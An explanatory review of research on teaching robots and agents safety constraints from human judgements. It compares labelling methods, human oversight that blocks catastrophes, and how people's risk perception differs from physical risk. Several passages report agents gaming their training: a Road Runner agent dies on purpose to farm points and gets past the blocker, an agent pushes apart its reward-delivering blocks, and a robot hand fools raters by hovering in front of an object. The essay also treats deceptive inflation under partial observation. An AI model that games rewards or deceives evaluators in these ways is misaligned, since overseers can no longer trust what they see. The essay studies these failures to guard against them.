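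Suppose the candidate rules are speed limits for passing people, and a person has called 0.3 m/s safe and 2 m/s unsafe. Any limit in between fits these labels, so the robot must stay at or below 0.3 m/s. Between runs, the robot can ask the person whether 1 m/s would be safe in a situation it has already met, without trying that speed. If the person says yes, the robot may go up to 1 m/s, and only speeds between 1 and 2 m/s remain uncertain.

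SABRE finds actions to ask about by rewarding the agent for reaching states where the rules conflict, while restricting it to actions known to be safe. A person then labels the uncertain actions in those states. After enough rounds, the agent trains on the real task, still restricted to policies that every remaining rule allows. Halving the permitted shortfall in reward adds a roughly fixed number of labels but at least doubles the number of training runs. In a small simulation with five steps per run, the agent needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, took no unsafe actions in 7,000 runs and ended with nearly the best possible reward.

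The safety guarantee mainly requires that the correct rule is among the candidates, that every label is correct, and that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe. For a vacuum cleaner, that policy could be to stand still, but a car on a motorway has no such simple option. The guarantee of good performance also has further conditions, including a learning algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward, and limits on how complicated the environment and the rules are.

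Bennett and colleagues call it a major limitation that one of the candidate rules must be correct. For example, if all the candidates are speed limits that ignore which way the person is facing, a "safe" label for passing someone face to face at 1 m/s also lets the robot pass behind someone at that speed.

SABRE forbids every unsafe action, so it doesn't add up costs and can't get their sizes wrong. But it also forbids brushing against a bag as strictly as knocking someone over.

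*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) later relaxed some of the conditions. Its method does not require a known safe policy for every state, and it guarantees with high probability that the agent takes only safe actions throughout each run. But it relies on an assumption that is strong for a corridor full of people, namely that a generalised linear model (essentially a weighted sum of known features put through a fixed curve) describes what is safe.

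Mistaken labels are harder to handle. A single wrong answer can make SABRE permanently discard the correct rule. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for noisy preferences and still keeps every policy the agent runs during training within its constraints. The method keeps a safety margin and limits the size of each update so that the policy cannot cross the boundary. But halving the permitted error multiplies the paper's bound on the number of human answers by at least 128.

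## What happens when real people give the labels?

In most of the robot experiments described so far, the judgements came from scripts that knew the true costs. Li and colleagues call this established practice and say that asking people would be too expensive. They allowed each method 20,000 answers. A person takes about eight seconds to compare two short clips, so one training run would need at least 44 hours of a person's time. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and that tests with people would be valuable.

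Using a script to give the labels is a fair first test, because a method that cannot learn from perfect labels is unlikely to learn from imperfect ones. But a script can only apply a specification that somebody has already written. If it applied the half-metre rule, an agent that learned to rush past people's backs would count as a success. These experiments test whether a program can recover a known specification, not whether people's judgements could replace one.

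A few experiments did use human labels. Dai and colleagues trained their chatbot on people's judgements. Li and colleagues reused that data for a test on a small language model, but another language model judged the results. Gong and colleagues used human labels only for their small driving test.

Unlike scripts, people have to see dangerous behaviour to judge it, but nobody should be hurt to produce a label. To prevent injuries, researchers have had people either stop the agent just before it does harm or judge hypothetical runs.

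### Stopping the agent in time

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a person between a learning agent and three Atari games. The person watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, the game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. After four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking permanently. The researchers set the network's threshold to err towards blocking harmless actions rather than missing catastrophic ones.

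Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

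Penalties worked less well without blocking. Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but could still cause one, never stopped causing them. In Pong, further training seems to have overwritten what the network had learned about the forbidden zone, so the agent had to enter the zone again to relearn it.

The remaining deaths in Road Runner occur because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the blocking network stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there to be caught. The training examples contained little like this, and the network did not block it. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network,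 after which the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

Two of the researchers did the watching themselves, and they estimated how the work would grow:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the labelling time was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. But the 166 comes from an untrained agent that often entered the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days. The safer an agent is, the longer someone has to watch it to learn about its remaining dangers. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate was at least a year.

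They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Someone watching the corridor robot could stop it before it entered a room, but might not be able to stop it in time if it is moving at 2 m/s and a person steps backwards.

People still do much of this watching. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), human-in-the-loop methods generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper presents a system for training real robots that gives these jobs to a second learning program and keeps human takeover as a backup.

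### Judging runs that never happened

The other approach lets the dangerous behaviour happen in a simulator learned from recordings. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes one version, ReQueST. It first trains a neural network to predict what each action will lead to, and this network serves as the simulator. It then searches the simulator for behaviour worth asking about, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The agent acts in the real environment only after the user is satisfied with the learned reward.

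ReQueST searches for four kinds of behaviour: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything already labelled. The search for high predicted reward would look for runs like the corridor robot's workshop shortcut, which the learned reward wrongly rated above the slow pass. A person could then label such a run unsafe before any robot had driven there. However, the simulator could show the workshop realistically only if its training data included something similar.

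In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. During training it started in one corner, and afterwards it started in the opposite corner, near the trap. As DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) explains, earlier methods found the goal immediately and stopped exploring, so they were unlikely to learn about the trap. Their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST correctly classified all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. But the users were simulated, and the recordings came from agents moving at random, which would be dangerous with a real robot.

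Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, used people both to explore the environment and to label behaviour. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena from its own viewpoint and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers trained a simulator on the recordings. In each of two rounds, one contractor watched clips generated by the simulator and drew a curve under each clip to show how good or bad every moment was. The two rounds took 10 hours in total.

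ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. The contractors had all of ReQueST's falls themselves while exploring, so more careful explorers could have brought the number close to zero. The finished ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, compared with three for the standard agent.

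In a second arena, two red blocks represented the machinery that delivers the agent's reward, and the distance between them determined how large the reward was. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task, because a person had marked touching the blocks as bad.

The curves did not specify everything. An agent that maximised them would have walked up to an apple and stood there, so the researchers wrote in a bonus of 100 points for eating it. They also could not test the finished agent in their simulator, which was too unreliable over a whole run. The method depends on people recognising an unsafe state, preferably with some warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where nothing looks dangerous until the cup is falling. They also expect that future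 AI systems might tamper with their rewards in ways people cannot recognise.

### A reason with each choice

The most detailed recent test with people is in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), where Ilias Kazantzidis and colleagues present a method called DROPJ. The task is to drive a car in a video game seen from above, covering as much of a winding road as possible while staying off the grass.

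The researchers recorded 600 games and trained a simulator on them. They mostly drove safely but sometimes left the road on purpose so that the simulator would include off-road driving. For a real robot, they suggest using records of past failures or staging harmless ones, such as dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. A person then drove in the learned simulator for about five minutes, again leaving the road on purpose. This driving replaced ReQueST's search, which took more than three minutes to produce a single clip.

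Next, the person judged pairs of short clips. They said whether the first clip was safe and whether the second was safe. Only if both were safe did they say which they preferred, usually because the car got further or took a difficult bend. The program turned these answers into a label μ for the first clip:

| Answers | μ |
|---|---|
| First clip safe, second unsafe | 1 |
| Both safe, first preferred | 0.75 |
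| Both safe and equally good, or both unsafe | 0.5 |
| Both safe, second preferred | 0.25 |
| First clip unsafe, second safe | 0 |

In ordinary preference learning, μ would be 1 for any choice of the first clip. The program then fits a reward function with the same cross-entropy loss as before, where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. Each pair changes the difference between the two clips' rewards with strength |p − μ|. At the start, when p is 0.5, this strength is 0.5 for a choice based on safety and 0.25 for one based on progress. When p reaches 0.75, at a reward difference of about 1.1, the progress pair has no further effect because its label matches the prediction. The safety pair keeps pushing the rewards apart, however large the difference becomes.

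Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models learned in this way prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives, but their proof shows only that a safety label has a stronger effect when the prediction is uncertain. The result of training also depends on how many pairs of each kind there are. Suppose the faster car leaves the road in 100 pairs, while in another 300 both cars stay on it and the person prefers the faster one. At first, the safety pairs push the reward for speed down with a total strength of 100 × 0.5 = 50, and the others push it up with 300 × 0.25 = 75. A network that can also detect grass would probably learn to tell the two cases apart, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will, or limit how often the trained car leaves the road.

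The theorem also doesn't cover situations that were missing from the clips. The car coped when the researchers changed the colour of the road or the grass, but drove much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned that grey was good and green was bad. A pair in which both clips are unsafe gets a label of 0.5, so touching the kerb and driving off into a field count as equally bad. Learned costs can be too low for a similar reason.

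### What the car did

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with two versions of plain preferences, one of which let the person call two clips equal. Each method used 500 comparisons, which took about an hour to judge. Plain preferences produced better driving than labels for single moments, but not clearly safer driving. The car often entered bends too fast and touched the grass or spun. With DROPJ, which adds stated safety reasons, the car slowed down for bends and stayed on the road.

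DROPJ's car spent less time on the grass than the car trained on plain preferences (p = 0.0036) and the car trained with the "equal" option (p = 0.0215). Its return, the game's total reward, was lower than that of the car trained with the "equal" option (p = 0.0058) but not significantly different from that of the car trained on plain preferences (p = 0.1624). Giving up some return for caution may be acceptable in a city centre but not on a racetrack.

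These p-values come from ten drives by the best model of each kind. They are good evidence that these particular models drove differently, but they do not measure how much the results would vary with new labels or another round of training.

The benefits were less clear when the road had several kinds of danger. The researchers added potholes and other cars and asked the person to name the most serious danger in each pair. Each danger had its own label strength. When they added only potholes, making safety labels stronger than progress labels improved both safety and return. When they added both, the same change reduced collisions with cars but increased contact with potholes and grass.

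Small changes in these strengths had large effects. When the researchers lowered the label for grass from 1 to 0.98 and left the others at 1, the car hit no other cars and very few potholes, but drove on the grass more. This is probably because, under the formula, a label of 0.98 stops widening the gap between the rewards once they differ by about 3.9, while a label of 1 never stops. When the label for collisions was weaker, the car also hit potholes more often, because other cars knocked it into them. The labeller said which danger was worst in each pair, but the designer chose the numbers that determined how the car traded one danger against another.

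### A second opinion and some wrong answers

A second person later judged the same 600 pairs for DROPJ. The researchers call a pair critical if at least one clip shows something unsafe:

| | Critical pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both people answered and agreed | 287 | 75 |
| Both answered and disagreed | 6 | 22 |
| Only one answered | 32 | 6 |

Both people skipped the remaining 172 pairs. Among the pairs both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the critical ones and 23% of the others. The 2% is encouraging, and the 23% matters less because disagreeing about which of two safe drives is better is fairly harmless.

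The 2% disagreement rate probably makes agreement look easier than it is. The two people could skip anything unclear, and both skipped 29% of all pairs, some because the simulator had produced a garbled picture and others because the case was debatable. If the 32 critical pairs that only one of them answered also count as disagreements, the rate rises to 12%. A real robot would still have to act in the situations that both people skipped. Larger, more diverse groups disagree about safety far more.

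The researchers also corrupted some of the first person's answers to test how many mistakes the method could tolerate. When they changed 60% of the answers about non-critical pairs, the cars trained on plain preferences performed much worse, but DROPJ's car lost only some of its return and hardly touched the grass. Those mistakes could move a label only between 0.25 and 0.75. Mistakes about critical pairs did much more damage. DROPJ's car showed some resistance when up to 10% of these answers were wrong, but its driving broke down above 15%. The early Road Runner agent also became much safer after a few labels were corrected, so even a few mistakes about danger can matter a great deal.

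Disagreement on 2% of critical pairs is well below 15%, but the two figures measure different things, because two people who agree can both be wrong. For instance, neither would have seen worn brakes in a video of the corridor robot, and both would have given the same wrong answer every time. Kazantzidis and colleagues also tried having several reward models flag answers that differed from their predictions. In a preliminary test, this caught obvious slips, but it would be less likely to catch a mistake the person had made consistently from the start.

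### Whose idea of unsafe?

Very few people supplied the safety judgements in these experiments, and the researchers had largely decided beforehand what counted as unsafe:

| Study | Who judged safety | What counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Two of the researchers | Entering the zone, shooting the barriers or losing a life |
| Rahtz and colleagues | One contractor in each of two rounds | Being near the edge or a red block |
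| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Two labellers | Touching grass or kerb, and in later tests potholes or cars |

Saunders and colleagues intended the overseer's decisions to define a catastrophe, so that nobody would have to formalise it. But for the experiments, they fixed the three outcomes in advance. The contractors had instructions to draw the curve below zero near a danger, and DROPJ's written protocol listed the cases one by one. In each study, a short program with access to the game's internal state could have checked the same conditions. Kazantzidis and colleagues used such a program to measure how often the finished car was on the grass.

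The people in these studies were therefore mostly applying a specification that someone had given them in words. Such labels are useful when a machine has only camera images, because a person can recognise a cliff edge that would be hard to define in pixels. The studies are a weaker test of whether people notice dangers that a specification omits, as they might with the fast pass. A stronger test would let people decide for themselves what was unsafe and compare their answers with a separate record of harm.

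Personal judgement affected the labels in DROPJ's experiment in debatable cases, such as when a car drove close to the grass without touching it. The first labeller either called these cases unsafe or skipped them, while the second mostly called them safe. The cars trained on each labeller's answers both stayed off the grass in their test drives and had about the same return, but the second labeller's car drove slightly more often along the very edge of the road.

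## How far do people's safety judgements match physical risk?

Comparing people's safety judgements with actual harm requires a record of harm, which Waymo's driverless taxis have but few other robots do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the taxis had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver. Their overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and 71% lower in Los Angeles. Yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed that year by the University of Southern California were sceptical that such taxis are safe, and that only 5% had recently used one.

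The residents could be right, because a crash rate counts a dented bumper the same as a death, and 50 million miles is a short record for judging the risk of very rare disasters. But few residents can have based their opinion on experience, and a constraint learned from such opinions could prevent the use of a car that would have reduced crashes.

### Gaps between cars

Most research on drivers' safety judgements has no crash record to compare them with, so it uses stand-ins for risk such as distance and speed. *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (del Re and Olaverri-Monreal, 2022) uses drone recordings of German motorways to examine 1,546 cases in which one car had just overtaken another and one of the two then moved into the other's lane. It assumes that drivers change lanes only when it seems safe, rather than asking them.

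They applied two measures at the moment each car began to cross the line. Time headway is how long the rear car takes to reach the front car's current position, and engineers usually consider anything below about 1 s risky. The other measure, PICUD, estimates the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a stop:

PICUD = (v_f² − vᵣ²) / 2a + gap − vᵣt,

where v_f and vᵣ are the speeds of the front and rear cars, a is a braking rate of 3.3 m/s², and t is a reaction time of 1 s. A result of zero or less counts as dangerous.

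| | Slower car moves in behind | Faster car moves in ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 832 | 714 |
| Mean gap | 10.7 m | 17.3 m |
| Mean time headway | 0.38 s | 0.62 s |
| Mean PICUD | 30.8 m | 50.3 m |

Drivers accepted much smaller gaps when moving in behind a faster car than when moving in ahead of a slower one, a highly significant difference. Perceived safety therefore appears to depend on the manoeuvre and on where the driver is sitting. Curved side mirrors distort distance, but del Re and Olaverri-Monreal doubt that the distortion is large enough to explain the difference.

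The average lane change of each kind fails the headway test but easily passes the PICUD test. When a car moved in behind another, the average speeds were 34 m/s for the front car and 29 m/s for the rear car. If both brake to a stop, the front car's braking distance is about 48 m longer, but the rear car travels 29 m before its driver reacts. A gap of 10.7 m therefore grows to about 30 m. Time headway does not account for the front car pulling away. In this case, the drivers' judgement looks better than the one-second threshold.

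The measures also gave conflicting results for 316 lane changes into a space between two other cars. Drivers left less room to the faster car ahead than to the slower car behind, which makes the car ahead look like the greater danger, but PICUD indicated that the car behind was. The study found a mismatch between drivers' behaviour and the standard measures, but it did not count crashes, so it can't show which matched the actual risk more closely.

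### Danger on a screen

Other researchers have asked people directly to rate risk. The largest of these studies, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who watched simulated motorway events as if riding in an automated car. They rated the most dangerous moment of each six-second clip from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how perceived risk rose and fell within each clip, partly from a simulator study in which 25 people had rated risk continuously.

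Clips with similar peak perceived risk could have very different averages. In one, the car followed another closely throughout, and the peak and average were both 5.41. In another, the car ahead braked suddenly, and the peak was 5.11 but the average only 2.78. The instructions asked people to rate the worst moment, so the ratings alone could not distinguish the two clips. This matters for learning a constraint because most learned cost functions add up costs over time. If people judge a run by its worst moment, their answers contain little information about how long the danger lasted.

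A neural network predicted the estimated curves from the cars' movements with a typical error of about 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 and 2.1 for two simpler physics-based models. Perceived risk is therefore fairly predictable, but it can still be wrong. He and colleagues warn that they did not calibrate perceived risk against objective risk, so we cannot tell from their data how far apart the two are. Their participants also had no control over the car and could not feel it move.

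Errors in people's judgements are easier to identify when researchers know the true value. Ju and Wallraven (2023), in *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving*, showed 78 students seven videos from a German racing circuit, with the speedometers covered. The largest group, 35 students, chose the same video as the fastest, although its average speed of 139 km/h was the fifth highest. The fastest video, at 161 km/h, got 27 votes. The driver in the video students chose most often overtook six cars, more than in any other video, and overtaking seems to have made the driving look faster than it was.

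People at the roadside also have trouble judging speed. In *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, observers of simulated traffic needed a difference of about 18 km/h, or 38%, to tell two speeds apart. A car going 38% faster has about 90% more kinetic energy. People judging the corridor robot from a video could easily miss a change in speed that makes a collision much worse.

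Judgements of risk also depend on which features of a scene people notice. In *Effects of roadside memorials on drivers’ risk perception and eye movements*, viewers rated roads with higher speed limits as slightly less risky, probably because the fastest roads had few junctions, bends or pedestrians. The viewers may have been right about the chance of a crash, but a crash at 110 km/h is likely to be worse than one at a lower speed.

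Seeing the outcome also changes the judgement. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), participants watched real videos of minor accidents. Their average risk rating was 4.01 when the video stopped 0.4 seconds before the accident and 4.61 when they saw it happen. Some increase is reasonable, because the accident is evidence that the situation was dangerous. But a robot that narrowly misses someone by luck may get a milder label than one that moves in the same way and hits them. The ratings were also more closely related to how bad participants expected an accident to be than to how likely they thought it was, whereas expected harm depends equally on both.

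### Reviewers who have the rule

People agree with a machine much more closely when someone tells them what to look for. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with a safe and an unsafe way to finish. In one, the robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. If the robot simply moves the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary success test would still pass the run because the can reaches the plate. When the researchers gave four robot control systems plain instructions, about 71% of the successful runs were unsafe.

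An automatic evaluator, which has access to the exact positions and contacts in the simulator, decides whether each run was safe. To check it, the researchers had people judge videos of 240 runs without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The percentages they report imply these counts:

| | People: unsafe | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: unsafe | 160 | 7 |
| Evaluator: safe | 2 | 71 |

The F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed violations, was 97.26%. Most of the runs were unsafe, so an evaluator that flagged every video would have scored about 81%, but the agreement is still very good.

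The reviewers were given each task's safety requirement. For the coffee can, they essentially had to check whether the robot moved it before making the bottle safe. They did not have to decide whether the bottle mattered, or whether a bottle that falls without breaking counts as harm. Agreement among reviewers who are applying a given requirement therefore does not show that the requirement is right. For example, reviewers who had the half-metre rule would probably approve the corridor robot's fast pass, even if many of them would have called it unsafe without the rule.

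Researchers could test whether people would have chosen the same requirements by showing the videos to a new group without any rule and asking them to point out anything unsafe. Most would surely notice a falling bottle. Fewer might object when a robot carries a dumbbell over a pair of glasses without touching them, though a SafeStage evaluator can count too little clearance as a violation. Viewers might also notice dangers that the evaluator misses because it checks only the one condition assigned to the task.

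The seven runs that only the evaluator flagged as unsafe may include violations that the reviewers could not see. The evaluator can register a contact force of just over 0.1 N, about the weight of a 10-gram object, if it lasts for several frames. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see in a video, and they treat the human labels as a visual check rather than a record of what physically happened.

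### What the camera misses

Training can make such blind spots worse, because an agent learns to do whatever gets good judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an example in which people compared clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a successful grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

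In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory behind this kind of failure. They assume that a person who sees only part of a run forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the run that seems better on average given that belief. The training program treats those preferences as if the person had seen everything, so it learns to score runs by how good they look, and the agent maximises that score.

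Suppose a pillar hides part of the corridor from the camera. A run in which nothing goes wrong is worth 10, and a run in which the robot hits someone is worth −20. When the robot disappears behind the pillar, the viewer thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing went wrong, so the run seems to be worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

A slow pass in full view is worth 6, so the viewer tends to prefer the hidden run, which they value at 7. If the robot hits someone behind the pillar every time, the hidden run is really worth −20, and the viewer overestimates it by 27. The robot learns to go behind the pillar, and more comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

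Lang and colleagues proved that if an agent trained in this way falls short of the best possible policy, it increases the viewer's overestimation, gives up some real value to make a better impression, or does both. The corridor robot does the first, which they call deceptive inflation. A robot that took a long detour just to stay on camera would be doing the second, which they call overjustification. Neither requires any intention to deceive. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same picture and that the program has unlimited comparisons.

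Designers can sometimes correct the error if they know what the viewer believes. Suppose the viewer is 90% sure that a run was uneventful and rates it 7. If other judgements establish that an uneventful run is worth 10, the program can solve 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × b = 7 and find that hitting someone is worth −20. But if the designers wrongly think the viewer was 85% sure, they get −10, half the true harm. In other cases, even a perfect model of the viewer's beliefs leaves several answers possible, and some of them could lead to very bad behaviour. Adding a second camera is likely to be easier than modelling what the viewer believes.

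Drivers' perceived risk often differs from objective risk. In *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, Huang, Yang and Hu (2025) attribute this to limited attention and working memory. They did not test that explanation but built it into a model that gives the most weight to objects ahead of the car and the least to objects at the side. Combined with a neural network, the model predicted the ratings of 20 drivers with 88% accuracy. A cost function trained on such ratings would miss the same risks the drivers miss, and adding cameras would not help if people cannot attend to everything they show.

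### What people believe about the agent

Someone can see a whole clip clearly and still misjudge it because they are wrong about how well the agent can perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A person who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives slightly less well than that, it could go over the edge by following that preference.

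They simulated this on a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent made random moves some of the time, and a script generated the preferences using an assumed rate of random moves, which could differ from the true rate. For an agent that never moved at random, preferences that assumed perfect control led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for preferences that assumed random moves half the time. For an agent that did move at random half the time, preferences that assumed perfect control did worse, with an average return of −8.45 compared with −7.36. Accurate assumptions usually worked best, but an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better with preferences that assumed perfect control.

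They also proved a bound for a simple setting in which people compare single actions. If someone misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 100 times δ, but the loss can reach that only if the agent spends almost all its time in the state where the mistake applies.

An experiment confirmed that such beliefs affect preferences. Three groups of people compared the same kinds of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Beforehand, one group watched a video in which the car drove well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Every clip they compared showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crashes chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

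The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers excluded many participants who failed attention checks and used only answers given with extreme confidence, which left 46 people in each group. Still, the result means a safety judgement can depend on something outside the clip.

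Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about the agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour as training continues. That would help with clumsy steering, but it would help with the corridor robot's worn brakes only if somebody had already found the fault.

### Harms that never appear

Some harms are so rare that people are unlikely to see them at all. If a robot injures someone once in 10,000 runs, and people watch clips of 500 runs, the chance that any clip shows an injury is

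1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If a robot injures someone in about one of every 10,000 runs, people judging clips of those runs would have to watch about 30,000 clips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury. At eight seconds per pair, that would take 33 hours, and the program might then have only one example to learn from. At the same injury rate, a fleet of 100 robots that each made 100 runs a day would injure about one person every day.

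Waymo's crashes are far rarer, at about one police-reportable crash per 780,000 miles. A ten-second clip at 30 miles an hour covers about 440 feet, so about one clip in nine million would show a crash.

One of the main advantages of human judgement over counting accidents is that people can recognise a hazard without seeing an injury. If the corridor robot rushes past people's backs in every run, a viewer can object to the first clip, even if the robot hits someone only once in 10,000 runs. The calculation applies fully when the dangerous run looks normal until the last moment, for instance because a wheel occasionally locks. A formula doesn't automatically account for locking wheels either, but once an engineer has included them in the model, a proof covers them even if a wheel locks only once in a million runs.

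Other harms happen after the clip ends. SafeStage keeps its simulation running for five seconds after the robot completes a task, to detect events such as an orange rolling off a plate or a bottle toppling. But a bottle left near the edge of a shelf may not fall until someone slams a door the next day. The evaluator can still flag this risk by measuring the bottle's distance from the edge. A viewer might notice the risk too, but only by thinking about what could happen after the clip ends.

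### When feeling safe is the goal

Perceived safety still matters despite these errors. People who share a corridor with a robot have an interest in not being frightened by it, even if it would never hurt them. They are also the best source of information about whether it frightens them, even when they misjudge the risk of injury.

Making a robot physically safer or easier to understand doesn't reliably make people feel safer. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robot research, describes an experiment in which clearer movements cut the time people needed to work out a robot's goal by 33% but did not improve perceived safety. In another study, a robot arm that adjusted its safety margin according to its uncertainty about a person's hand movements reduced violations of its safety zone about tenfold, but the researchers did not measure how safe people felt.

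Pandey and colleagues studied how safe 61 people felt with a robot that simulated carrying casualties to an ambulance. About half rode on the robot, and the others stood nearby. People felt safer when the robot behaved predictably and when they were in a good mood. The riders felt less safe with repeated exposure.

The researchers summarised each person's caution in a single number, ρ. Their safety index is roughly the person's distance from the robot minus the robot's stopping distance and a minimum gap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and then raised to the power ρ. They set the ends of the scale at 0.46 m and 3.7 m. A robot 2.1 m away that approaches at 0.3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² then scores 0.50 for a person with a ρ of 1, and 0.25 for a more nervous person with a ρ of 2. But changing ρ never changes which of two situations scores higher, so the index cannot represent someone who minds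 a slow approach from behind more than a fast one from in front.

Perceived safety can also affect physical safety by changing what people do. *Which cycling environment appears safer?* (2024) trained a model on people's comparisons of Berlin street photographs to predict which streets look safe for cycling. It notes that people who consider a route unsafe are likely to travel another way. Perceived safety is therefore the right measure for a planner who wants more people to cycle, although it may not show where cyclists get hurt. Similarly, if people in Los Angeles avoid driverless taxis that crash less often than human drivers and drive themselves instead, their fear could lead to more crashes.

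## Do people agree on what is safe?

A designer who collects safety labels from many people usually combines them into one learned constraint. That works best if everyone has the same constraint in mind and their labels differ only by accident. Suppose three people label a video of the corridor robot slowly passing someone as unsafe, while most others label it safe. The first confused it with the previous clip. The second thought the phrase "unsafe behaviour" in the instructions included startling someone. The third understood the instructions and believes that a robot should never come within arm's reach of a person who has not agreed to it.

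*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: mistakes in doing the task, unclear instructions and different values. Mistakes call for better training and checks for the people giving labels, unclear instructions need rewriting, and different values call for deliberation about how to take account of them. A majority vote, the usual way to settle disagreements, treats all three alike.

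When people disagree about what is safe, it is often hard to tell whether the instructions were unclear or their values differ. A designer can make the instructions clear by deciding whether "unsafe" includes startling people, but that decision is a choice about values. Clarifying the vague principles in AI companies' published rules, such as one favoring answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", also requires choices about values.

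### Inferring a rater's rules

Asking people to explain every label takes time, and psychologists have found that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each person's rules from the labels alone. They call the result an annotator policy model, where "policy" means a set of rules about content rather than an agent's way of choosing actions.

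The researchers first use a language model to help them list concepts that may matter for safety, such as weapons or medical advice. A program records which concepts each text contains, then searches for short rules that reproduce the person's labels. A rule can join several concepts with "and". A text counts as unsafe if any of the person's rules applies to it, and safe otherwise.

For the corridor robot, one person's labels might fit a rule that combines two concepts, "unsafe if it approaches from behind and moves fast", while another's might fit "unsafe if it comes within half a metre". A designer could compare the two rules to see why these people disagree about both the fast pass and the slow pass.

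Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on labels from five language models and on the reference labels of two safety datasets. The rules correctly predicted between 71% and 91% of the labels on new texts. For one language model, the rules got 73% of the labels right but caught only 47% of the texts it had labelled unsafe. In another test, the researchers told a model to treat weapons as safe in one round of labelling and drugs as safe in another, and the inferred rules recovered the difference. None of these results is for an individual human rater.

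### What raters objected to

The human labels came from DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study disagreement about the safety of chatbots (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). The part that Oesterling and colleagues used has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer. A group of 123 people in the United States, chosen for a spread of ages and ethnic backgrounds, rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. Most such datasets have only three to five raters per item. A second part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India.

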